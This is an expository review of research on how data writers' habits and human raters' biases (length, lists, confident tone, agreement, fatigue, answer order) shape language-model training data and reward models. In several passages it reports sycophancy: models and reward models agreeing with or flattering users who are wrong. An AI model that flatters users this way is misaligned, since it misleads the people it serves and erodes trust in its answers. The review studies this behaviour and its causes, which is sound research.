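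A model that relied only on the writers' habits would get nearly all the edited pairs wrong, because the second sentence still pointed to the old label. A model trained on ordinary SNLI got about 73% of them right, so it was mostly using the first sentence, even though it could have done quite well on its training data without it. It did badly on one kind of edit, from neutral to true, scoring 42% on 50 pairs. It scored 91% on the normal test set, and it may have done worse on the edited pairs because it relied partly on cues in the second sentence, or because those pairs were harder. Srikanth and Rudinger recommend treating a high partial-input score as a warning that a model might be ignoring part of its input, and then changing that part to find out.

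### Written answers for today's models

Most of these experiments used models that are small by current standards, and developers now mainly use written examples to teach a language model how to answer. The written answer is the target, so there is usually no separate label for the wording to give away. A writer's habit can still become a shortcut if it links a feature of the prompt to a particular kind of answer.

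Sentence form is one such feature. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained the open OLMo-2 models on 21,606 facts. Each type of fact had its own grammatical pattern, so statements about which country a place is in always used one pattern and statements about genre used another. The largest model completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual pattern but only 40% in a pattern from another subject. It also scored 93% when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites, so the form of the sentence mattered more than its meaning. The words still had some effect, since accuracy dropped to 13% when random words filled the pattern.

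That experiment linked form and subject perfectly, which few real datasets do, so Shaib and colleagues also tested models on tasks from FlanV2, a large public collection of instructions and answers. On prompts about the sentiment of tweets, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2's score fell from 85% to 48% when the wording followed another task's template, though such a template may also make the task less clear. On a task derived from SNLI, the same model fell from 61% to 46%, while Llama-4-Maverick, a much larger model from Meta, fell only from 84% to 81%. Shaib and colleagues advise developers to vary sentence structure within each subject.

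A cue in the written answers doesn't always do much harm. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted cues such as an irrelevant date in the correct answers, or narrowed the range of answers, in either 10% or 90% of the training data. They then tuned Llama models of three sizes on this data. Raising the share from 10% to 90% often lowered accuracy, most clearly when the planted answer was that a passage contained no answer, but in some arithmetic tasks accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Training models to imitate the written answers worked better than training them on preferences when the questions were about documents, but worse for arithmetic.

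The cue's reliability may explain much of this variation. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, tuned three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which a tag reading "Reward: 5" always appeared beside the correct option. When they moved the tag to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. The effect was just as strong with a nonsense word in place of "Reward", and telling two of the models to ignore the tag hardly reduced it. Without the tag, the models still answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly, so a test that left it out would not have shown that they relied on it.

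On another set of questions, Jia and Wu varied how often the tag marked the correct option in training. One of the models followed the tag to a wrong answer 95% of the time when the tag had always been right in training, but only 5% of the time when it had been right half the time. This fits Srikanth and Rudinger's results. The words that give away SNLI's labels are individually rare and often misleading, so a model has to read both sentences to do well in training. But nothing in training penalises a model for following a tag that is always there and always right. A developer should therefore worry most about habits that are close to universal, such as a data supplier's template that appears only on approved answers.

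Language models also have such habits when they write the examples. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B nearly the same instructions that SNLI's workers had received. A classifier that used only the second sentence was right on 86% to 96% of the models' examples, compared with 72% of the human-written ones. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 sentences, usually to contradict a caption about some other activity. Some of the words that gave away the label came from the example in the prompt, as had also happened with the human workers.

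These are older models, and Proebsting and Poliak studied their unfiltered output, which many developers would filter before using. But mixing several models' output might not reduce the habits much. A classifier trained on one model's sentences did much better on the other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that the models shared many habits.

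## What raters reward besides quality

A rater who judges two answers thoroughly has to read both, check the facts and work out which would serve the user better. Raters can notice much more quickly that one answer is longer, has headings or sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of raters to score models' answers from 1 to 5 and another group to mark ten kinds of error in the same answers. Refusal to answer, which is easy to spot, lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

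Raters' choices don't reveal their reasons, because an answer with headings may also be longer and better organised. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a program to find the features on which paired answers differed in seven preference datasets, then estimated how each feature correlated with raters' choices, holding length constant. Preferences varied considerably between datasets. For example, answers with jokes and informal language were more likely to be chosen on Reddit, but less likely to be chosen in two datasets built from paid raters' choices. As Movva and colleagues note, these are correlations, so they can't show that a rater chose an answer because of a feature.

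### Length, lists, jargon and vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual pairs to isolate five features. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, then rewrote each answer to exaggerate only that feature, such as length. Because rewriting can also change other things, such as polish, the model then rewrote the exaggerated version to take the feature back out. The researchers compared only the two rewritten versions.

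Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For four of the features, the judges were online workers in the United States and Britain who had passed a test for AI rating work. The vagueness pairs needed expert knowledge, so the researchers judged those themselves. Four reward models, all trained on a public collection of preference pairs called Skywork, scored the same answers.

| Exaggerated feature | Pairs in which most people chose it | Pairs in which reward models chose it |
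|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Lists and similar structure | about 90% | 89.5% |
| Technical vocabulary | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Agreement with the user | about 50% | slightly less often than people |
| Vagueness | far less often than the models | about 61% |

The majority chose the padded version in only a third of the pairs, even though a long answer looks thorough and a rater has to read it to find out whether the extra words add anything. That favours the first explanation for the 650 longer answers in 1,000 pairs, that raters want completeness and longer answers tend to be more complete. But these raters had good reason to read carefully. Each judged at most three pairs per feature and had to justify every choice in writing, whereas the people who produce training data may judge hundreds. The reported agreement rate also implies that all three raters gave the same verdict on only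 about one in six of the length pairs.

The study's clearest preference was for structured answers, which the majority chose in about nine pairs in ten, although both answers in a pair were meant to have the same content. Lists are quick to scan, and two lists are easier to compare than two essays. Movva and colleagues found the same preference in ordinary use on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. Headings, lists and bold type were associated with a 19-point higher chance of winning.

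Technical vocabulary can suggest expertise, and a layperson can't easily tell whether a writer has used it correctly. Hosking and colleagues found that answers raters considered more complex also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.53. But when the researchers checked the answers, they found fewer factual errors in the more complex ones, so the raters may have been right to prefer them. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, the majority chose the jargon-heavy version in only 20.9% of pairs. That isn't very surprising, because those versions were meant to be written in language suited to technical experts, while the questions were single sentences from Chatbot Arena users.

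A vague answer is hard to prove wrong, and it can look comprehensive if it touches on many aspects of a question. There is little evidence about how ordinary raters judge such answers. The three researchers who judged the vagueness pairs knew the subject, language technology research, and knew what they were testing.

### Confident tone

People tend to believe confident statements, and checking them takes time. To test whether this affects raters, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to answer authoritatively or cautiously. Raters then marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

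The raters missed factual errors overall, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They marked more errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, although the researchers had found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. An assertive tone therefore made the raters worse at a task with a right answer, which is stronger evidence of a harmful habit than a preference for that tone would be. The researchers knew the hypothesis, so their own checks may have been somewhat biased.

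Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. Hosking and colleagues point out that assertiveness may raise the scores, or raters may describe an answer as assertive because they already think it is good.

Raters reward confidence in some datasets and penalize it in others. Movva and colleagues found that in HH-RLHF, a dataset in which Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question were 14 points less likely to be chosen. On Reddit, definitive answers had an 8-point advantage. But in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, answers that asserted a definite opinion did 8 points worse than neutral ones. Many people probably want a definite answer to a practical question, such as how to fix a leaking tap, but not to a contested moral question, such as abortion.

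### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. A rater who wrote the prompt may enjoy being told they are right, and a rater who doesn't know the subject may not notice that the user is wrong.

The best-known early evidence that raters contribute to sycophancy comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023). The researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF for 23 features, then used those features in a statistical model to predict which answer raters preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though any single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by at most about 6%. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers.

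In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user with a helpful one that explained the mistake. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The experiment shows that a well-written falsehood can fool raters, but because they were judging replies to someone else, it doesn't test whether they like hearing their own views confirmed.

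Agreement is often the right response, and the 2023 analysis of HH-RLHF didn't separate warranted agreement from flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated them in three datasets by having a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

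| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Community Alignment is a dataset of choices by people in five countries. Its overall gap is small partly because 70% of its answer pairs were equally agreeable, compared with 40% in HH-RLHF. Excluding these ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

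Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the idea that models flatter people because raters generally prefer agreement. That seems right for HH-RLHF, where raters rewarded agreement most when the user was correct. But Chatbot Arena voters, who wrote the prompts themselves, clearly favoured answers that backed invalid claims about morals or relationships. Rewarding agreement is risky even when it is warranted, because a reward model trained on many valid claims may learn to reward agreement in general.

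Sycophancy also has sources other than raters. Sharma and colleagues saw it in a model before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier training contributed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 finished models.

### "Delve" and "nuanced"

Language models overuse certain words, most famously "delve". Tom Juzek and Zina Ward, researchers at Florida State University, have twice tested whether raters are responsible. A rater in a hurry might treat a word like "intricate" as a sign of quality because spotting a word is quicker than assessing an argument.

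In their first study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Juzek and Ward identified 21 words that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts since 2020 without an obvious reason, and that ChatGPT used more than human authors did. They then asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without such words. The raters showed no clear preference overall, but they disfavoured abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI.

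The follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), compared two versions of a small Llama model, one before and one after instruction tuning and training on preferences. Both versions continued the same 9,853 abstracts. The trained version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the earlier version. Juzek and Ward then had the trained model write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts, and discarded any that contained notorious words such as "delve". From the rest, they made 30 pairs of abstracts. The two abstracts in each pair were similar in length, but one had many of the words the trained model favoured and the other had few.

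Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. The version with more of the favoured words won 52.4% of the 4,039 ratings they kept, which is suggestive evidence of a preference at best. Juzek and Ward call the preference highly significant, but their main test treats every rating as independent, and the ratings came from about 210 people judging the same 30 pairs. A second model they fitted, which allows for this, implies a standard error of about 1.6 points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. When the favoured words included "nuanced", the version with more of them won only 46.6% of the time, though training had raised the use of that word more than any other.

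Juzek and Ward discarded nearly half the possible ratings, mostly from people who failed attention checks or answered too fast. This is normal practice, but it removed many of the hurried raters who would be most likely to judge a text by a single word, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

The origin of such a taste is also unclear. Some commentators suggest that "delve" is more common in the English of countries where raters live, such as Nigeria. Juzek and Ward found no support for this in collections of regional English, although most of these contain only about a million words. They also suggest that raters tend to be young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Even if the 52.4% preference is real, it corresponds to a score gap of only about 0.1 in the Bradley–Terry model, so training would have to amplify it greatly to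 produce an eighty-fold increase in a word's use.

### Reward models don't simply copy raters' tastes

In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, human preferences explain why reward models favor lists, but not why they favor length and jargon, which people mostly rejected. Averaged over the five features studied, the reward models chose the exaggerated version in more than 60% of pairs. They disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs, compared with about half for random choice. Some disagreement was unavoidable because the people disagreed so much with one another.

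Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how the difference in a feature between two answers correlated with the choice between them. On the counterfactual pairs, the average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose the answer with more of a feature, while the model was clearly more likely to choose it.

The researchers looked for the cause in 2,500 pairs from the models' training data. When only one answer contained jargon, that answer had won 54.4% of the time, compared with the 65.5% mentioned earlier for lists. So people slightly favored jargon in the training data, but the majority chose it in only a fifth of the pairs where it was the main difference.

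One likely explanation is that jargon in ordinary answers often comes with real expertise, which raters want. A reward model's training data shows which answer won but not why, so the model can learn to score jargon highly even in answers that lack expertise. If this is what happened, the model learned a shortcut from raters who had no bad habit and were choosing reasonably.

The evidence on this is inconclusive because different people supplied the training data and the later judgements. Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that raters may notice a feature more when it is isolated. The rewritten answers were designed to exaggerate the features, and people who like a few technical terms may well dislike a paragraph full of them.

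As a remedy, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on counterfactual pairs. They started with training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, then used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer and left the preference labels unchanged. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs for each feature.

After this, conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. The average gap between how often people and models chose the exaggerated version halved, from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. But the improvement was uneven:

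| Feature | Change in conflict with people, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Technical vocabulary | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists and similar structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the first two changes are clearly larger than chance would produce. The method was unlikely to help with lists, because the models already favored them about as much as people did, and every added pair trained the models to favor them less. A developer who uses the method needs to know what people prefer before deciding which features to train against.

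### Which biases remain in strong reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four recent and one older. One of them led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. The researchers mostly used questions with known answers, so they could tell when a model rewarded some other feature over correctness.

To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues gave reward models school mathematics problems with a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a padded correct answer nearly three times as long. The older model favoured padding. Several of the newer ones penalised it, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for longer answers, and Fein and colleagues think this reversed the bias. If they are right, the newer models' shortcut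 comes from the people who selected the data, even if the original raters had the opposite habit.

All five models also penalized uncertainty. When a correct answer began with a statement that the speaker wasn't entirely sure, the models' accuracy in preferring it to a wrong answer dropped by 22.6% on average. To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues used only questions that a model had answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models followed the suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time.

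They also report two biases that earlier work on reward models had not described. One concerns the order in which answer options appear. The other is a sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models, with rewards tending to rise or fall with how typical a text was of a given model compared with others. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4. A reward model may therefore favour a policy because the policy's phrasing resembles text from a familiar source.

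Their correction works inside the reward model. Before it gives a score, the model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues average these lists over padded answers and over concise ones, and take the difference as the direction that represents length. They scale this direction to length 1, call it p, and remove it from every new answer:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

The model then computes its score from h′, so moving along p no longer changes the score. The method needs few labelled examples and no retraining.

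| Bias | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|
| Length | Narrowed the accuracy gap between padded and concise answers |
| Dislike of doubt | Reduced in all five models |
| Order of options | Reduced in three models |
| Agreement with the user | Couldn't reduce agreement with wrong users without other costs, such as less agreement with correct ones |
| Style of particular models | Too entangled with content for this method, in the researchers' view |

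Combining the three workable corrections lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the corrected models picked the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, they were right 62.8% of the time, up from 62.1%.

The correction can also discard useful information. In another test, Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the label a model preferred and whether the model was right. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, whose preferences had already been informative. The same problem is worse for agreement with the user, because a reward model should favour agreement when the user is right.

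### When a longer answer is a better one

Length and structure often help readers. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and mentioning an important exception makes an answer longer. On this view, a preference for such answers is mostly good judgement, and a developer who removes every trace of it will make the model worse. This can happen, as it did with the newer models that became biased against long correct answers.

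*Judging the Judges* (2026) uses two sets of answer pairs to help tell whether a judge favours longer answers out of habit or for their content. In 50 pairs, one answer is padded. In another 25, one answer is complete and the other stops after about 40% of the text. A judge who goes by length alone will choose the longer answer in both sets, while one who judges by content will do so reliably only in the second. The test is meant for language models that act as judges, but it would work equally well with people.

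In about nine pairs in ten, most raters chose the version with a list, but the list may have made the answer easier to use. Researchers could test this by giving the two versions to separate groups of readers, asking them to carry out the instructions or find a fact, and comparing their speed and mistakes. If readers did no better with the list, that would suggest raters were rewarding the format itself. Hosking and colleagues made a similar comparison for confident tone, between raters' error marks and their own careful checks.

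Giving raters more time or a reliable reference would also help show why they prefer confident answers or certain words. If the preference fades when checking becomes easy, raters were probably relying on these features instead of checking. If it stays the same, they may simply like them.

If raters reward a feature because it is helpful, they should also prefer it mainly when the prompt calls for it. Raters with good judgement should prefer a list for packing suggestions and prose for condolences, whereas raters following a habit would prefer the list both times. As expected from good judgement, raters in HH-RLHF and Community Alignment favoured agreement more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral claim was invalid, but Chatbot Arena's voters did the opposite.

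## How fatigue, order and time of day change ratings

A rater's habits can change during the day. Someone who checks every claim at ten in the morning may only glance at headings by late afternoon, and the dataset records both judgements in the same way. The best measurements of this come from a similar job, judging search results.

### Scores at Microsoft Bing

Microsoft pays people to grade how well a web page answers a search query, and uses the grades to compare versions of its search engine, Bing. In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) analysed several hundred thousand of these grades from about 20 combinations of language and region. Judges chose from five grades, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 ("bad") to 100 ("perfect"), with 25 points between adjacent grades.

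| Factor | Change in score (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Hour of the day | −3.79 to +2.71, relative to the average |
| Day of the week | −1.02 to +1.22, relative to the average |
| Time in the session | +1.09 per hour |
| Seeing the same website again | +0.5 each time |

Scores were lowest between 2 and 6 a.m. in the judge's local time and highest in the morning and early afternoon. Two versions of a search engine usually differ by a few points at most, so if judges graded the old version before dawn and the new one at lunchtime, the new one could look better just because of when it was graded.

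Perhaps the people who work at night are simply stricter. To allow for this, Thomas and colleagues used mixed-effects models, which give each judge a personal baseline and estimate how scores move around it:

score = overall average + judge's baseline + effect of the hour + error

The time of day still had an effect, so a change of staff between day and night doesn't explain it. The pages may also have differed somewhat from hour to hour, because the system could only randomise among those available at the time.

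In this study, a session is a run of labels without a break of more than an hour. Scores drifted up by 1.09 points per hour, a small change equivalent to one page in 23 moving up a grade after an hour. Consecutive scores also became more alike, and each label took about 0.16 seconds less than the one before. Thomas and colleagues think that tired judges find it easier to assume a page is adequate than to check it. Practice also makes people faster, but it wouldn't obviously make them more generous. The researchers acknowledge that the layout of the buttons might make judges more generous if the good grades were easier to click.

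The hourly figure also averages opposite trends. Scores rose during daytime sessions, most steeply in those at the start and end of the working day, and fell during overnight sessions. Subtracting 1.09 points per hour from everyone's scores would therefore steepen the overnight decline.

The first label in a session affected the ones that followed. If it was "bad", later labels were 9% more likely than usual to be "bad", and if it was "perfect", they were 47% more likely to be "perfect". The second label was the most likely to match the first, and the effect disappeared some time after the tenth. Judges received pages in random order, so runs of similar pages probably don't explain the effect.

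In a separate task, judges saw two pages of search results side by side and chose the better one. Experienced judges saw each pair in both arrangements, and being on the left raised preference for a page by about 2%. A thousand untrained people compared a page with a white background to the same page with a glaring neon green background. They chose the green page 32% of the time when it was on the left and 21% when it was on the right.

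The judges who graded single pages had read tens of pages of guidelines and passed a test, and auditors kept checking their work. Microsoft paid them by the hour, so they had little reason to rush. Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among people with less training and more incentive to hurry. That seems likely, though they didn't test it on the same task.

Ratings depended far more on the judge than on when the judge worked. After adjusting for position in the session, judges' baselines ranged from 7 to 79 points, with the middle half falling within a 13-point range. But a drift that most judges share remains in the average of a large group, where differences between strict and lenient judges partly cancel out.

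### From a tired rater to a spurious cue

A rater who becomes more generous is more generous to both answers in a pair, so their preferences wouldn't change much. Tiredness matters if it changes what the rater looks at. For example, a tired rater may stop verifying what both answers claim and consistently choose the longer one, even when the extra text is padding.

Suppose that a dataset contains many pairs whose answers are equally good but differ in length. Attentive raters choose the longer answer 50% of the time and tired raters 80% of the time, and tired raters supply 30% of the labels. The longer answer then wins

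0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.59

or 59% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a score gap of log(0.59 / 0.41), or about 0.36, in favour of length. The reward model can't tell which labels came from tired people, so it learns the mixture, and later training can enlarge the gap.

Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the tired raters' mistakes come partly from habit, not just chance. The observed share will usually be within about 3 points of 59% with 1,000 labels, and within 0.3 points with 100,000.

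Asking several people about each pair can strengthen the bias toward longer answers. If three raters judge every pair independently and the majority decides, the longer answer wins about 63% of the time, which raises the score gap to 0.55. A majority vote increases the advantage of whichever answer is more likely to win a single vote, whatever the reason.

The percentages in this example are invented, and the result depends on them. If tired raters supplied only 10% of the labels, the longer answer would win 53% of the time and the gap would be 0.12.

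Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, put the same reasoning in a general form:

p̄ = p₀ + fδ

Here p₀ is the chance that a rater in a normal state prefers a given answer, f is the share of labels made in an altered state, and δ is how much that state changes that chance. In the example, p₀ is 0.50 and both f and δ are 0.30.

Their paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, but no measurements of raters. It is more about distress than tiredness. They suspect that people under sustained strain, for instance from reading about abuse or self-harm, may come to prefer answers that immediately validate the user's feelings. If so, the habit should be strongest on prompts about distress and nearly absent on neutral ones.

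Raters who share a vendor, a shift and a workload may be in the same state at the same time. Survey statisticians use the design effect, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, to measure how much such similarity increases the variance of an estimate, where n is the number of people in each group and ρ is the correlation between members' answers. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. The average shift, fδ, stays the same but is harder to estimate. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters, so the 0.1 is only an illustration.

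An incident at Bing suggests that many raters can be in the same state at once. In April 2021, a quality measure that normally varied by about 0.1 points from day to day fell by nearly 1.5 points almost overnight. Thomas and colleagues found no change in the judging system that would explain the fall, and new labels brought the measure back to normal. The fall coincided with the start of a major religious festival, and the biggest changes came mostly from countries where many people observe it. Nobody asked the judges how they felt, but they may have been tired or hungry.

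### The order of answers and questions

Bing's experienced judges slightly favoured the option on the left, but people who compare chatbot answers show no consistent preference for either position. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people judge each pair of answers. The overall verdict favoured the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They suggest that raters may have remembered the later answer better, or that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. According to *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time when the order was random.

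A small bias towards answers in one position does little harm if the order is random. Each kind of answer then gains from the bias as often as it loses, so the bias adds noise without favouring any feature of the answers. But if one model's answers usually appear in the favoured position, the reward model may learn to reward that model's style, such as its frequent headings.

Language models that replace human raters are also affected by order. All three models in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* favoured the second answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose among four models in random positions, and found stronger position biases when GPT-4o simulated those people. Newer models may be less biased, and a developer who uses one as a judge can easily show it each pair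 in both orders.

The order of questions matters too. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which people judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. They found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first, and in 39.3% when it came second. Preference raters often answer several questions too. Wang and colleagues had their raters score each response for verbosity and other qualities before choosing between the two, which may have made the raters think more about length.

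### Raters who contradict themselves

If temporary states such as fatigue affect choices, people should sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgements. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a rare test of this on real preference pairs. Participants compared answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

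| First judgement | Same answer preferred again |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All pairs | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

These numbers are too small to show much about the difference between slight and strong preferences. Close calls are plausibly less stable, though, and they are also the pairs that a glance at length could most easily decide.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched existing data for people who contradicted themselves. They analysed scores out of 100, not choices between two answers, from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, and PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. One person in PRISM gave the same reply to "Hello" a score of 10, then 50, then 100. Across PRISM, about 20% of the pairs of scores that the same person gave to nearly identical items were at least 15 points apart.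 The figure was 36% in PluriHarms, where the matched prompts were similar in meaning but not identical.

These contradictions don't seem to average out as random errors largely would. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

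That is a large effect, but some of it may be a statistical artifact. Someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so high scores and consistency may go together for that reason alone. Removing any large group of raters will also flip some close verdicts. The remaining raters aren't necessarily right, since a person can be consistently too strict.

Ghafouri and colleagues think inattention explains the contradictions at most in part, because people who passed attention checks also contradicted themselves. They also could not predict who would be inconsistent from demographics, politics or psychological traits. Temporary states such as tiredness might still play a role, but the study provides no evidence that they do, because it did not measure how tired anyone was.

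### Reasons for choices people didn't make

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has swapped your choice for the alternative. In the original experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and most of them then explained their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. Wu (2026) tested this with preference pairs in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people each read pairs of chatbot answers, chose the better one and explained why on the next page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected answer under a heading that called it the participant's choice.

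Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page showed the other answer instead, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Explanations written after an unnoticed swap were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write.

The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were wrong, and in ordinary work nobody swaps the answers. Some participants may also have noticed the swaps and said nothing, since 40% showed some awareness of them and a few who never objected described them afterwards. Even so, the result weakens the common safeguard of asking for a written reason. The request may encourage people to read more carefully before they choose, but a fluent reason is poor evidence that they did.

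Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in some pairs. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps wiped out nearly all of what the models learned, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. If raters are least reliable on close calls, their mistakes are concentrated in the pairs where they do the most harm. But the experiment reversed every label in the selected 30%, whereas real raters would get many close pairs right.

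Random errors also strengthened the link between an answer's length and its score. The correlation was 0.16 in the undamaged data, but 0.39 when Wu swapped half of all labels at random, which left no information in them about which answer was better. The models must have picked up this preference for length from something other than the labels. So even tired raters who choose at random may make a reward model more dependent on length, by weakening the evidence about everything else.

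### What raters read before they choose

A record of what raters read comes closer to showing when they skip the check that takes more effort. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces PreferRead, a dataset built from 1,000 HH-RLHF pairs with three raters per pair. Raters had to move the mouse over blurred text to reveal the words, which recorded what they read and for how long.

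Raters seldom skipped words at the beginning of an answer, but they skipped more towards the end. They also skipped more words in the answer they rejected, about 22 on average, compared with 16 in the one they chose. They probably often recognised the worse answer early and stopped reading to save effort. As a result, raters may miss a mistake in the last paragraph, while the paragraph still makes the answer look thorough.

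Pairs of raters who agreed had read about the same share of the words as pairs who disagreed, so skipping words wasn't linked to less reliable choices. Rereading an answer was more common among raters who agreed, and going back and forth between the two answers was more common among those who disagreed. Raters showed no bias towards the first or second answer.

PreferRead can't show the effect of fatigue, because each person judged only ten pairs. But the mouse-tracking method would suit a study of fatigue well. If people who judged 200 pairs skipped more words and chose the longer answer more often in the last 50 than in the first 50, that would be good evidence that they had switched to an easier way of checking.

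### Whether speed gives tired labels away

Rating software can easily record how long each choice takes, but discarding the fastest labels as careless may also remove good ones. Bing's judges sped up as their sessions went on, and a quick label may come from a tired rater, a practised one or an obvious pair. Slow labels are also ambiguous, because the pair may have been hard or the rater may have been interrupted.

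In PreferRead, raters who disagreed with each other had read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word) than those who agreed (315). De Langis and colleagues take slow reading as a sign of uncertainty. If they are right, a rule that discards quick labels will remove many of the clearest judgements and keep the doubtful ones.

Psychologists have found that people choose faster when they have a strong preference, so a reward model might learn more if it gave a wider score gap to pairs that raters decided quickly. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tried this. It ranked choices by speed only within each rater's work and among texts of similar length, because people differ in their normal speed and longer texts take longer to read.

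They tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset of judgements by 227 crowdworkers, with four raters for each pair. Response time was a poor signal of how strong a preference was. One likely reason is that the recorded time also included stating the strength of the preference, judging separate qualities and justifying the choice. Agreement among the four raters was a better signal, and using it raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points.

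This was a test of preference strength, so it doesn't rule out using speed to detect tiredness, but the same extra questions would make speed a less clear sign of tiredness too. Agreement is also a weak test of tiredness, because tired raters who all choose the longer answer will agree with one another.

Extreme speeds are still informative, since nobody can read 300 words in three seconds. A cut-off at that level will catch people who aren't reading at all, but it will probably miss a conscientious rater in the sixth hour of work who reads the first half of each answer and picks the longer one. A better warning sign would be a rater spending less time per pair than they did earlier on texts of similar length, especially if their choices changed at the same time.

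### The missing measurement

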